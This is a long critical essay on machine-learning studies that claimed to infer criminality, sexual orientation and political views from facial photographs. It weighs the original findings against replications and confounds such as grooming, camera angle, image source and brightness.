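Wu and Zhang may be right about the cultural difference, and Calling Bullshit found the idea intriguing, but it doesn't show that their classifier detects criminality. A classifier that separates relaxed mouths from tense ones is detecting expressions, whatever people call them, and a man's expression can change without any change in his criminality. Their reply also weakens the original paper's claim that every face was neutral. However, Wu and Zhang's critics were judging from six photographs and a handful of averaged faces. Neither side counted the smiles in all 1,856 pictures, so smiling remains a very plausible but unmeasured explanation.

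The objection about clothes began with the sample portraits, in which only some of the men wore white-collared shirts. A classifier could have learned to detect the collar. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped the images to the faces before training and had printed the full portraits only as illustrations. This is a good answer, and Calling Bullshit had already assumed that the training images were cropped.

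But the collars also led Wu and Zhang to concede a more important problem, social class. Confidentiality rules had kept the men's background information from them, and they now expected accuracy to drop if they could control for class. About half the non-criminal men were graduates, and having a portrait on a website suggests a certain kind of job. Years of outdoor work, a poor diet or cheap dental care can all leave marks on a face that remain visible after the shirt is cropped out.

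Wu and Zhang wrote that if social class explained part of the accuracy, the result would point to social injustice, which was why they had thought it might matter to the social sciences. A study of how poverty affects people's faces, or whether it raises their chance of conviction, could well be worth doing. But it would need data on income and education, which Wu and Zhang did not have, and it would not support their original conclusion that a classifier can reliably infer criminality from a face.

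### When people do the judging

An earlier psychology study, cited by Wu and Zhang, had the same problem. Valla, Ceci and Williams (2011), at Cornell University, asked people to tell criminals from non-criminals using photographs of white men, and in some cases the participants could. Bowyer and colleagues found that the criminals' pictures were mugshots of people under arrest, while the non-criminals' pictures showed students on campus. They concluded that the participants had been telling two sets of photographs apart rather than criminals from non-criminals.

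In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, Rule, Krendl and colleagues measured how much a mugshot changes the impression a man makes. They collected photographs of 38 Nobel Peace Prize winners and 38 minor celebrities who had been arrested, all white men. Two groups of students rated the faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Both groups saw the laureates, but one group saw the celebrities' mugshots and the other saw press photographs of them.

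Students who saw the celebrities' mugshots rated their trustworthiness at 3.13 on average, far below the peace laureates' 4.23. Students who saw the celebrities' press photographs rated them at 4.02 and the laureates at 3.96, a difference well within chance. The type of photograph had therefore accounted for the whole gap between the two groups. The laureates also looked more trustworthy to the students who saw them among mugshots.

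Rule and colleagues then compared offenders with similar men in similar photographs. They matched 15 executives, shown in company portraits taken before their arrest for fraud, with 15 others of the same rank in the same industries. They also matched 25 American soldiers convicted of war crimes with 25 holders of the Purple Heart, a US military medal for the wounded. The fraudsters averaged 3.85 and the other executives 3.97. The war criminals averaged 4.01 and the decorated soldiers 4.12. Neither difference was statistically significant.

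In another of their experiments, the researchers photographed 46 students under identical conditions, gave them a timed test with a $100 prize, and watched through a one-way mirror to see who cheated by working after the bell. Twenty-six did. Ratings of how trustworthy the students looked were unrelated to whether they cheated. The same raters judged how extraverted the students were somewhat better than chance, so the photographs were good enough to judge at least one trait.

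These experiments are strong evidence about photographs but weaker evidence about faces. In both matched comparisons, the offenders scored slightly lower for trustworthiness, as a physiognomist would predict, and groups of 15 or 25 men are too small to rule out a slight real difference. Rule and colleagues tried to compensate by analysing the results rater by rater, but using fifty raters does not make up for having only 15 fraudsters. The raters also judged trustworthiness, not criminality, and Wu and Zhang had argued from the beginning that a program might find cues too subtle for people to see.

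A later Cornell study by Royer (2018), *Convictable faces*, came closer to testing criminality itself because all its photographs came from the same source. People still distinguished the two groups slightly better than chance. Bowyer and colleagues, who criticise attempts to predict criminality from faces, accept the result but describe the accuracy as low. Royer concluded that context outside the face probably drove many of the participants' decisions, and warned against using the findings in criminal justice.

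Differences between photo sources cannot explain Royer's result, because all the photos came from one source. Court verdicts might explain some of it. Calling Bullshit cites research, mostly from the United States, in which juries were more likely to convict unattractive defendants than attractive ones. If looks affect verdicts, faces will predict convictions a little better than chance even if they have nothing to do with who commits crimes, and taking the photos more carefully will not remove the effect.

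## What did the study that claimed to detect sexual orientation from faces find?

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, at Stanford University, found that a classifier could tell gay from straight people in dating photographs much better than chance, and better than human judges. The press first reported the work in September 2017, and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published it in 2018 as *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*. All the training photographs came from one dating website, so the study avoided the source confounding that ruined the mugshot study. The classifier very probably found a real difference between the two groups' photographs. It is much less clear that the difference is in the shape of the face, or that hormones in the womb cause it, as Wang and Kosinski proposed.

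### From dating profiles to scores

According to The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, Wang and Kosinski downloaded about 300,000 images of roughly 75,000 men and women from a popular American site with public profiles. They used face-detection software to discard pictures that showed several people, an unclear face or a face turned away from the camera. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, removed anyone who did not look adult and white. Wang and Kosinski then dropped some users at random to make the gay and straight groups equal in size and similar in age. That left 35,326 images of 14,776 people, including 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians.

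Wang and Kosinski labelled users by the sex of the partner their profiles said they were looking for, so a man looking for men counted as gay. They left out bisexual people, though they accept that some may have ended up in the other groups.

Each photograph then went through three steps:

1. VGG-Face, a neural network that University of Oxford researchers had built for face recognition, turned the face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski did not retrain it.
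2. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing data, replaced the 4,096 numbers with the 500 combinations that best captured how the faces varied.
3. Logistic regression, which Wu and Zhang had also used, turned the 500 numbers into a probability.

With x₁ to x₅₀₀ for the numbers, w₁ to w₅₀₀ for the weights and b for a constant, the last step is:

probability of being gay = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀₀x₅₀₀))

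Only the weights and the constant depend on the labels. Wang and Kosinski tested them by cross-validation, as Wu and Zhang had. Howard (2017), a data scientist and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote that its introductory course taught this modelling technique first. Training such a model took under 20 seconds on a server that rented for 90 cents an hour.

Wang and Kosinski chose VGG-Face because a network that recognises the same person in different photographs should be mostly unaffected by whatever changes between them. They reasonably expected the numbers it produces to depend on fixed features. But Howard cites an analysis by Tom White, a researcher at Victoria University, who used the same network to tell happy faces from neutral ones with an AUC of 0.92. The numbers can therefore also reflect glasses or a beard, which even helps a network recognise a man who has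 one in all his pictures.

### What the 81 percent means

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photograph per person | 81% | 71% |
| Classifier, five photographs per person | 91% | 83% |
| Human judges | 61% | 54% |

Some accounts, including The Nation Thailand's *AI comes out of the closet as gay spotter* (2017), give 74 percent for women from one photograph. That figure appears in a version of the abstract that circulated before publication. The published abstract, reproduced in MindBlog's *computerized gaydar threat to privacy* (2018), gives 71 percent.

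All these percentages are AUCs, so 81 percent is how often the classifier gave a random gay man a higher score than a random straight man, not the share of men it labelled correctly. Howard called the word "accuracy" misleading here.

The word "accuracy" confused both sides of the argument. Critics objected that a program could beat 91 percent by calling every man straight, since about 93 percent of men are. In *Author Note*, a collection of replies to critics, Kosinski and Wang agreed and answered that raw accuracy is a poor way to judge a classifier. They could have rejected the comparison, because the 91 percent figure is an AUC, and a program that gives every man the same score has an AUC of only 0.5. But the figure is still little help in estimating how many mistakes the classifier would make in a population where few people are gay.

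The five-photograph figures also come from a minority of the users. The collection averages 2.4 images per person, so at most about a third of them could have had five. More pictures reduce the effect of one odd angle or expression, and give the classifier more information about how a person usually dresses and poses.

Kosinski posted anonymised data and code, with a little random noise added to the measurements. The statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of these files (Gelman (2024), in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*). The reanalysts shuffled the records five million times and repeated the balancing step after each shuffle. They always got at least 3,994 gay men and 3,760 lesbians, more than the paper reports. When they shuffled a later version of the files and retrained the classifier, every AUC was below 0.57. Gelman had not checked their work, but thought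 the dataset had probably not been assembled quite as described.

Wang and Kosinski need to explain the mismatch in the counts. The low AUCs are harder to interpret, because the order of the records shouldn't affect a link between faces and labels. The shuffling may have accidentally separated the faces from their labels, which would push any classifier's AUC towards 0.5. The reanalysis is a reason to distrust the exact figures, but not a strong reason to think the classifier found nothing, since Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, also beat chance with a new set of dating photographs.

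### Human judges and "gaydar"

Psychologists had been testing people on this task for nearly two decades, and Leuner summarises the main experiments. In 1999 Nalini Ambady and colleagues found that people judged sexual orientation better from moving pictures than from still ones, with the best result, 70 percent, coming from silent ten-second video clips. In 2007 Ambady and Nicholas Rule showed people photographs for as little as a twentieth of a second. People still guessed better than chance, and looking longer made no significant difference. Rule and Alaei reviewed this research in *Gaydar* (2016) and attributed people's success to subtle cues.

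Other researchers got weaker results. In 2015 Cox and colleagues found that judges did no better than chance with photographs from dating profiles. In *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences* (2016), Rule's group answered doubts about the quality of the photographs by pointing to experiments in which people did about as well from body outlines, or from points of light attached to a moving body, with no face visible. These experiments support the existence of gaydar but give little support to physiognomy, because people can learn ways of standing and walking from those around them. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018), Gelman, Mattson and Simpson argue that gaydar exists only within a social setting and makes little sense as a purely biological measurement.

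Wang and Kosinski recruited their own judges on Mechanical Turk. Because the judges scored only 61 and 54 percent, Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain much more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret.

That conclusion goes too far, because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled faces, while the judges had no practice. Howard points out that a fair comparison would have let the judges study labelled examples first. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017) adds that people may see every relevant cue and still combine them badly. A judge can notice a baseball cap, sideburns and an eyebrow piercing without knowing how much each should change the guess, so a classifier could outperform untrained judges using only cues they can also see.

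Kosinski and Wang also concluded from the judges' low scores that the dating pictures could not have been especially revealing, "at least, not to humans", because the judges did no better than people in earlier studies who saw standardised laboratory photographs. But if the classifier can use facial cues that people miss, it can also use cues in grooming or camera angle that they miss.

### Noses, necklines and baseball caps

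Wang and Kosinski tested what the classifier relied on by covering one part of each picture at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. For men, the important areas were the nose, eyes, eyebrows, cheeks, hairline and chin. For women, they were the nose, the corners of the mouth, the hair and the neckline. Wang and Kosinski take these results as evidence that the classifier used the face and not the background. It mostly didn't use the background, but it did use the neckline, which is clothing. The method also can't show whether the chin mattered because of its shape or because of a beard.

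Wang and Kosinski next made composite portraits by averaging the 100 faces that the classifier rated most likely to be gay and the 100 it rated least likely. Galton had instead averaged whole groups of convicts. They also drew average outlines from the 500 faces at each extreme. The "gay" male composite had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair. The "lesbian" composite had a larger jaw, a smaller forehead, less eye make-up, darker hair, less of a smile and a higher neckline. Straight men and lesbians more often wore baseball caps, which left a shadow on the composites' foreheads.

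Calling Bullshit objects that the faces at the extremes of the classifier's ranking may not be typical of gay or straight people in general. It suggests splitting the photographs into two random pools, training a classifier to tell the pools apart and making composites from the faces it classifies most confidently. That would be a useful control, because the two ends of almost any ranking of faces will look somewhat different. The study's composites are best read as showing which features the classifier had learned to use.

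Wang and Kosinski also ran a test that is harder to dismiss, in which the classifier used only facial landmarks, the positions of points around the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and edge of the face. With five photographs per person, it reached an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women, compared with 0.91 and 0.83 for the full system. The outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming was an unlikely explanation because people cannot easily change the contour of their faces.

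Skin, make-up and hair colour cannot affect the landmarks directly, and most of the signal for men remained when these features were excluded. But camera angle and expression can shift the landmarks, as they could in Wu and Zhang's photographs. Calling Bullshit notes that Wang and Kosinski did not test any specific shape difference for statistical significance, and calls for three-dimensional measurements of the faces themselves.

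In another test, Wang and Kosinski used a model that predicts only whether a face is male or female, and treated its output as a measure of femininity. Gay men's faces scored as slightly more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces as slightly more masculine than straight women's. These differences were statistically reliable, but femininity alone identified gay men with only 57 percent accuracy and lesbians with 58 percent. This single score therefore captures little of what the full classifier used, although the classifier may have combined gendered features in more detailed ways.

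### The Facebook test

People choose dating photographs to attract a partner, so Wang and Kosinski also tried their classifier on Facebook pictures. They looked for users who listed a same-sex partner and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". The classifier distinguished these users from straight people with 74 percent accuracy, which Wang and Kosinski call comparable to its performance on the dating photographs.

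The straight people in this test still came from the dating site. Howard reports that the researchers did not know how to identify straight users on Facebook. This is again source confounding, but in a milder form. The classifier had trained only on dating photographs, so it could not have learned that Facebook pictures meant "gay". But Facebook pictures might have scored higher regardless of the user's sexuality, just as Bowyer and colleagues' classifier labelled most of the FERET portraits criminal. The test could not rule this out without straight Facebook users. The gay users were also unusually open about their sexuality, and may have been equally open in how they presented themselves.

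### Hormones before birth

Wang and Kosinski interpreted their results using prenatal hormone theory, which concerns androgens, hormones such as testosterone that make bodies develop in a typically male direction. The theory holds that male fetuses exposed to too little androgen tend to become gay men, and female fetuses exposed to too much tend to become lesbians. Because androgens also shape the face, Wang and Kosinski expected gay men to have smaller jaws, slimmer eyebrows, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians to show the opposite pattern.

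An early version of the paper claimed "strong support" for the theory. The published abstract uses the weaker phrase "consistent with". How much weight that consistency deserves depends partly on the independent evidence for the theory, which differs between the sexes.

In other mammals, androgens at critical periods of development lead to attraction to females, and low levels lead to attraction to males (Swift-Gallant, Di Rita and colleagues, 2021, *Differences in digit ratios between gay men who prefer receptive versus insertive sex roles*). Researchers can't ethically test this experimentally on people, so they study conditions such as congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a genetic disorder that exposes fetuses to excess androgens (reviewed in Daae, Feragen and colleagues, 2020, *Sexual Orientation in Individuals With Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia*). They also use indirect markers, most often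 the length of the index finger relative to the ring finger, which differs on average between men and women.

Some evidence links prenatal androgens to sexual orientation in women. On average, lesbians' finger ratios suggest more androgen exposure before birth than straight women's. *Biological, genetic, neurological and environmental influences on homosexuality* cautions that this marker is indirect and the evidence mostly correlational. In a review discussed in *Fetal Androgens and Human Sexual Orientation* (Pasterski, 2017), the neuroscientist Marc Breedlove concluded that fetal androgens contribute to attraction in women but found no evidence that they do in men.

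*Biodevelopmental Correlates of Sexual Orientation in Men* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found no significant link between finger ratio and sexual orientation in men. Defenders of the theory reply that averages may hide differences among gay men. Swift-Gallant and colleagues found that finger ratios differed between gay men who preferred different sexual roles. Some evidence also suggests that both unusually high and unusually low androgen levels are associated with homosexuality in men. If so, the theory no longer predicts that gay men in general will have feminine faces.

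A better-replicated finding is that a man's odds of being gay rise with each older brother he has. According to *The motivational architecture of sexual orientation across development and evolutionary persistence*, the leading explanation is that the mother's immune response changes over successive pregnancies with boys. That would also be a prenatal cause, but a different one from a shortage of androgens.

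The theory therefore has its weakest support in men, for whom the classifier worked best. This counts somewhat against Wang and Kosinski's interpretation but doesn't refute it, since men's photographs might be easier to classify for other reasons. Their test was also unlikely to refute the theory. As Calling Bullshit points out, if the faces had not differed, a supporter could have said that the hormones act mainly on behaviour. Genes, diet or exercise could also produce a difference in faces.

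Kosinski and Wang now say that their results do not prove the prenatal hormone theory, but that the agreement between the two is a reason to trust the classifier. Differences in grooming would produce the same agreement. Lesbians wore less eye make-up and gay men had less facial hair, and nobody thinks that prenatal hormones directly determine who wears make-up. Colin Klein, a philosopher writing in The Conversation, objected to calling these styles gender-atypical, because that treats straight women's grooming as the standard for all women.

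### The privacy warning

Wang and Kosinski said they published to warn people, and wrote that they would be "delighted" to be wrong. They stress that they built no new tool, which is fair, since they combined a free face-recognition network with textbook statistics. In *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study* (2017), Kosinski worried that governments and companies already use such technology while the public and lawmakers seem unaware of the danger. He asked The Economist not to name the dating site, to discourage copycats.

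Kosinski and Wang's warning does not depend on prenatal hormones. They argue that gay people would be at risk even if the classifier used only grooming and lifestyle, because many of those choices are unconscious and hard to change. They are right about public profile pictures. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a person identified as gay would be in danger whether the classifier relied on their beard or their jawbone.

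Wang and Kosinski also warn about security cameras and photographs taken without permission. The source of the signal matters a great deal for these images, because they may not show the angle, expression and clothes that a person would choose for a dating picture. The study tested pictures that people had chosen to post of themselves, so its results cannot show how well the classifier would work on images taken in these other ways.

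## Were the sexual-orientation classifiers reading face shape, or grooming and pose?

Grooming and the way people photograph themselves account for some of the signal, but it is still unclear how much would remain without them. Two researchers have repeated Wang and Kosinski's experiment with new dating photographs, and both predicted orientation better than chance, even from pictures so blurred that no nose or jaw is visible. However, their measurements gave little support to the critics' best-known explanation for the differences in face shape, that gay and straight people hold the camera at different angles.

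### What a questionnaire could predict

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, examined Wang and Kosinski's composite faces and noticed the difference in eye make-up and the faint outline of glasses on the average gay man. These are presentation cues, features that a person can choose or change. To see whether such differences exist beyond one dating site, they surveyed 8,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, asking 77 yes/no questions, such as "Do you have a beard?", along with questions about gender and sexual orientation.

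The answers matched the composites. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less than straight women did. Men attracted only to women were 35 percent more likely than same-sex-attracted men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and among men under 31 they were 75 percent more likely. Same-sex-attracted people wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Differences in eyesight are unlikely to explain this, at least among women under 40, because straight women in that group reported vision defects at about the same rate as same-sex-attracted women but wore contact lenses more often.

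Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men might have thinner beards because of too little androgen before birth, and that the straight composite might look darker because testosterone can darken the skin. The survey data fit simpler explanations. Same-sex-attracted men in their forties had as much facial hair as other men. Agüera y Arcas adds in a later book, *Who Are We Now*, that gay men aged about 30 or 55 had stubble more often than straight men of the same age, although gay men under 45 had it less often overall. That pattern could easily come from fashion but not from a hormone shortage in the womb. Straight men were also 29 percent more likely to work outdoors, which could explain the darker skin in their composite.

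The survey's most striking result concerns prediction. Take one lesbian and one straight woman at random. If only one of them wears eyeshadow, guess that she is the straight one, and otherwise toss a coin. If s is the share of straight women who wear eyeshadow and l is the share of lesbians who do, then:

P(correct) = s(1 − l) + ½[sl + (1 − s)(1 − l)] = ½ + (s − l)/2

This rule was right 63 percent of the time, so the two groups' use of eyeshadow must have differed by about 26 percentage points. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then added six more questions, on make-up, coloured lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking one's looks in glasses and working outdoors. A simple linear classifier using all seven answers was right 70 percent of the time. This figure measures the same thing as Wang and Kosinski's AUC for women, which was 0.71 using one photograph per woman.

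By contrast, even a real bodily difference between two groups, such as height, can be almost useless for classifying individuals. In the survey, 2 percent of lesbians were over six feet tall, compared with 0.5 percent of straight women. Yet guessing that the taller of two women was the lesbian worked only 51 percent of the time, because nearly all lesbians are of ordinary height.

The comparison with the classifier is good, but it covers only women. The essay gives no such figure for men, for whom Wang and Kosinski's classifier did best. Similar scores also don't prove that the classifier and the questionnaire relied on the same information. A classifier could in principle get 71 percent from jaw shape while a questionnaire gets 70 percent from answers about eyeshadow. Still, the survey makes the women's result look much less remarkable, since seven facts about style and habits predict sexual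 orientation about as well.

### Selfies from above and below

Eyeshadow cannot explain how the classifier performed when given only facial landmarks. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed camera angle as the explanation. A camera held slightly below the face makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter, the forehead smaller and the smile weaker. Apart from the smile, these are the differences Wang and Kosinski reported between straight and gay men. If straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and gay men from eye level, straight men will appear to have bigger jaws even if the two groups' jaws are the same size.

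The composites offer some support. The nostrils, which show more from below, are darker on the straight man than on the gay man, and darker on the lesbian than on the straight woman. This fits the idea that straight men take photos from below, straight women from above and gay people from straight ahead. Agüera y Arcas also cites a 2017 study of Tinder profiles in which men were more than twice as likely as women to take photos from below, and women were about 50 percent more likely than men to take them from above. The study covered heterosexual people, so the idea about gay people remained a guess.

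The output of VGG-Face, the face-recognition network Wang and Kosinski used, varies with the angle of the head. Tom White, who had tested the network on facial expressions, also trained a classifier on its output to detect which way a head was turned. The classifier identified the right-facing heads among 576 test images without error.

### Picture quality and human judges

Psychologists had been having a similar argument about human "gaydar". Cox and colleagues reported that the photographs of gay people were of better quality than those of straight people. When the researchers controlled for quality, the judges could no longer tell the groups apart. On this view, people who seem to read sexual orientation from a face are partly responding to the photograph.

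Rule's group disputed this in *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, citing roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people judged sexual orientation better than chance from photographs of faces or parts of faces. That number is weak evidence if many of the articles share a flaw. Experiments that remove obvious cues are a better reply. WIA Report's *Study Finds College Students Are Adept at Distinguishing Sexual Orientation* (2012) describes one in which students saw cropped greyscale faces for less than a second. The researchers had excluded anyone with facial hair, glasses, make-up or piercings, and the students still did well, so grooming was probably not the whole explanation. Expression, lighting and camera angle could still have helped.

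Another experiment, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, varied who had chosen the picture. People identified gay men with about 58 percent accuracy from photographs on social media. When the researchers switched to Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted, accuracy fell to 52 percent, which removed most of the judges' small advantage over chance. A friend's snapshot may also be a worse picture of a face, so the drop can't be attributed to self-presentation alone.

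### Two new sets of dating photographs

Leuner, then a master's student at the University of Pretoria, downloaded about 500,000 photographs from three dating sites and kept 20,910, all of people aged 18 to 35. The people came from many countries and were mostly white or Asian. Leuner rebuilt both of Wang and Kosinski's classifiers, one using VGG-Face and the other using only landmarks.

The second replication is the first chapter of *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), a doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University by Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the original study. A version of the chapter appeared in the same journal as the original study, as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). Dawei Wang collected 412,446 photographs from an American dating site and kept 31,762 photographs of white users aged 18 to 40. The study paired every gay user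 with a straight user matched for sex, age and number of photographs.

These are the AUCs from one photograph per person:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dawei Wang | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Both replications comfortably beat chance, and Kosinski and Wang list them as successful, which is fair as far as the existence of a signal goes. But both scored far lower on men than the original classifier did, and both did better on women than on men, the reverse of the original result. Any difference in bone structure between gay and straight people should be similar in two samples of white Americans on dating sites. Self-presentation could easily differ from one site to another, so the reversal mildly favours the critics.

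Leuner's own figures are probably too high, because the photographs of gay and straight people came mostly from different websites. All the straight people's photographs came from one general dating site. That site had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for lesbians. These two sites supplied 91 percent of the downloaded photographs of gay people. A classifier could have scored well by recognising a website's image compression, as Leuner acknowledges. It could also have learned to recognise ethnicity, if the sites drew their users from different countries.

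A second problem is the testing. Leuner describes splitting the data at random into 20 parts and does not mention keeping each person's pictures together. If they were split up, a network could score well by recognising people it had trained on, as with the mugshots. Dawei Wang used a single site and kept each person's pictures in the same part, so the lower scores in the last row of the table are more trustworthy.

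Leuner's landmark classifier reached 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women. In the original study, the outline of the face was at least as useful as any other part, but in Leuner's data the eyes were the most useful, the outline was the least useful part for women, and the nose was useless for men. This weakens Wang and Kosinski's argument from the outline but doesn't refute it, because Leuner's international sample contains a wider variety of faces, which could hide a small difference in jaws.

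### Beards, glasses and tilted heads

Leuner also tested some of the critics' explanations. In the new photographs, 57 percent of the straight men and 44 percent of the gay men had facial hair. Leuner made a smaller collection in which exactly half of each group had it, then retrained the classifier. The AUC for men was 0.67, against 0.68 before, so the classifier clearly did not depend on whether a man had facial hair.

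The same test with glasses gave the same score, but this result is much weaker evidence because gay and straight men in this sample were equally likely to wear glasses (20 percent of each), so there was no difference to remove. Among the women, 20 percent of the lesbians and 4 percent of the straight women wore glasses, but Leuner could not run the test on them because too few straight women did. Leuner also did not balance make-up, the cue that had worked best in the survey.

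Another experiment borrowed the critics' own faces. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed themselves in a stereotypically straight style and again in a stereotypically gay one, changing the camera angle, glasses, facial hair and make-up. Leuner put these six pictures of three people through three classifiers. Each classifier gave both pictures of a person the same label. If every label were a coin toss, the chance of nine matches out of nine would be:

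(½)⁹ = 1/512, or about 0.2 percent

But a coin toss is the wrong baseline, because a classifier that leaned heavily towards one label would also be consistent. The two pictures of each person also had similar lighting and backgrounds, and clothes of the same colour. The third classifier was given only versions too blurred for anyone to make out a jaw, and it was just as consistent as the others. Leuner admits that the sample was very small, but the thesis abstract describes the models as "invariant" to such changes, which six photographs cannot establish.

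The results on head pose weaken the critics' case more. Leuner used software to estimate how far each head tilted up or down, and found that this angle had a correlation with sexual orientation of 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. The largest correlation for any angle was 0.16, for sideways tilt in men. But tilting the head sideways doesn't change the distances between landmarks, so it cannot explain the face-shape results. Dawei Wang trained a classifier on head angles alone, and it was right 53.4 percent of the time for women and 52.2 percent for men, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

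Both researchers had first discarded photographs in which the head tilted up or down by more than ten degrees. According to Dawei Wang, the original study had removed turned faces too. The two researchers found very little difference in selfie angle, the cause the critics had proposed, so it looks too weak to explain much, particularly for men, whose landmarks had given Wang and Kosinski their best evidence. However, the software estimates tilt from a flat picture, where a lowered camera and a large chin can look alike, so it may have missed some real differences in angle.

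### What a blurred photograph gives away

In one test, Leuner shrank each face image to five by five pixels, leaving 75 numbers (a red, green and blue value for each pixel). A classifier trained on these tiny images reached an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, almost the same as the landmark classifier. When Leuner reduced each image to a single coloured pixel, the score was barely better than chance.

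A grid of 25 squares is too coarse to measure a nose, though it may still show roughly how much of the frame is hair. The result shows that colour and brightness carry enough information to match the face-shape classifier, whether that information comes from make-up, lighting, complexion or the background. It doesn't show that the full classifier used this information, since two programs can assign the same label using different information. Some of the difference in colour may also have come from the websites, because the gay and straight photographs came mostly from different ones.

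Dawei Wang's single-site data avoid that last problem. Averaging the predictions over each person's photographs, Wang got these AUCs as the pictures lost more and more of their content:

| What the classifier saw | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cropped picture | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Picture with a rectangle covering the central half | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Only the outermost 3.3 percent | 0.57 | 0.54 |
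| One pixel (three numbers) | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The cropped pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the outermost 3.3 percent of each picture is a frame less than two pixels thick, which Wang calls "image background". Some of this frame is probably hair or clothing, but hardly any of it can be face.

Wang exaggerates the size of these effects, however. With half the picture covered, the dissertation gives a Cohen's d of 2.3 for women and calls it huge. Cohen's d is the distance between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, and for bell-shaped scores it is related to the AUC by a standard formula:

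AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a d of about 0.43, which most psychologists would call small to medium. The scores in the bottom rows are even lower, but they matter because a classifier given images with no visible face should score 0.50.

Brightness may also explain why the straight composite had darker skin. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the gay men's faces averaged 0.443 and the straight men's 0.426. The backgrounds differed by about the same amount, 0.415 against 0.397. Neither testosterone nor a tan would change the background, so the hormonal explanation for the darker skin looks unnecessary, as does the critics' explanation that straight men are more tanned. The gay men's pictures were probably just brighter, perhaps because of where the men took them or how they edited them. *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys,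 clones* (2017), a sarcastic post on Andrew Gelman's blog, had already suggested photo filters.

Dawei Wang also used software to score 12 features of each picture, including facial expression, smiling, glasses and head angle. Together, these features gave an AUC of 0.61 for women and 0.55 for men. Wang describes the women's figure as almost comparable to the 0.70 from the whole picture, which understates the gap. The 12 features leave much of the whole-picture performance unexplained, especially for men.

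Smiling was among the most useful features, but such cues can be unreliable. Straight men smiled more than gay men in Dawei Wang's sample, while gay men had clearly bigger smiles in Leuner's composites. If a classifier learned from Wang's sample to associate smiling with being straight, that association would make it less accurate on Leuner's images.

### Kosinski and Wang's case for the face

Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but argue that grooming is not enough to explain the classifier's results. Their case is stronger when their scattered replies are combined with later results. The classifier still works when it is given only facial landmarks or only the outline of the face. Balancing the samples for beards makes almost no difference, and head angle is a weak cue. A critic has to assume that many separate habits happen to change the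 pictures in the same direction, while a tendency towards gender-atypical faces would explain the differences in the jaw, nose and forehead together. Kosinski and Wang add that research has also found gender atypicality in gay people's hobbies, occupations, speech and ways of moving.

This is a serious argument, and no single cue does explain the result. But removing cues one at a time can't show that anatomy is responsible, because the classifier can still use the cues that remain. When Dawei Wang removed the face, the classifier still beat chance, but that doesn't show that faces are irrelevant. The comparison with speech and movement also supports the explanation from grooming and pose. If gay people are on average less typical of their sex in how they talk and walk, we would expect them to be less typical in how they pose and dress for a photograph, even if their bones don't differ.

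Kosinski and Wang's evidence that their classifier ignored the background is compatible with Dawei Wang's results. A classifier may rely little on the background when the face is visible, yet learn to use it when nothing else is available.

Weight is a possible explanation that fits neither side's account very well. Rule and Alaei cite research in which gay men had thinner bodies than straight men. Thinner men usually have thinner faces, and so narrower jaws in photographs. This would be a real difference in face shape that would show up in facial landmarks regardless of grooming or camera angle. But it would not be fixed, and explaining it would not require prenatal hormones. None of these studies recorded weight. Fixed anatomy is also still possible, and some researchers have linked nose or forehead shape to sexual orientation.

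The choice of photographs is the main obstacle to answering this question. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Wang and Kosinski argued that self-taken pictures increased the "ecological validity" of their results, meaning that the results would apply to the pictures people really post. These pictures were the right choice for a warning about privacy but close to the worst for a claim about face shape, because the people in them controlled nearly everything that the researchers needed to hold constant. Dawei Wang thinks that face shape and self-presentation probably both contribute, and concludes that dating photographs are not suitable for answering questions about face shape.

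### Politics, and photographs taken in a laboratory

The best-controlled evidence from this line of research concerns political views. Kosinski's first study of them, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), again used posted pictures. It covered 1,085,795 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who had stated their politics on Facebook or a dating site. The classifier correctly distinguished liberals from conservatives more than 70 percent of the time. Kosinski acknowledged that such pictures reflect expression and self-presentation as well as face shape.

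Facial photographs also show age, sex and ethnicity, which are all related to politics. Among the American dating-site users, 72 percent of the liberals were women, compared with 60 percent of the conservatives. Given equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, a program that classified every woman as liberal and every man as conservative would be right 56 percent of the time. A predictor of politics can therefore beat chance using sex alone, which a predictor of sexual orientation trained separately on men and women cannot do.

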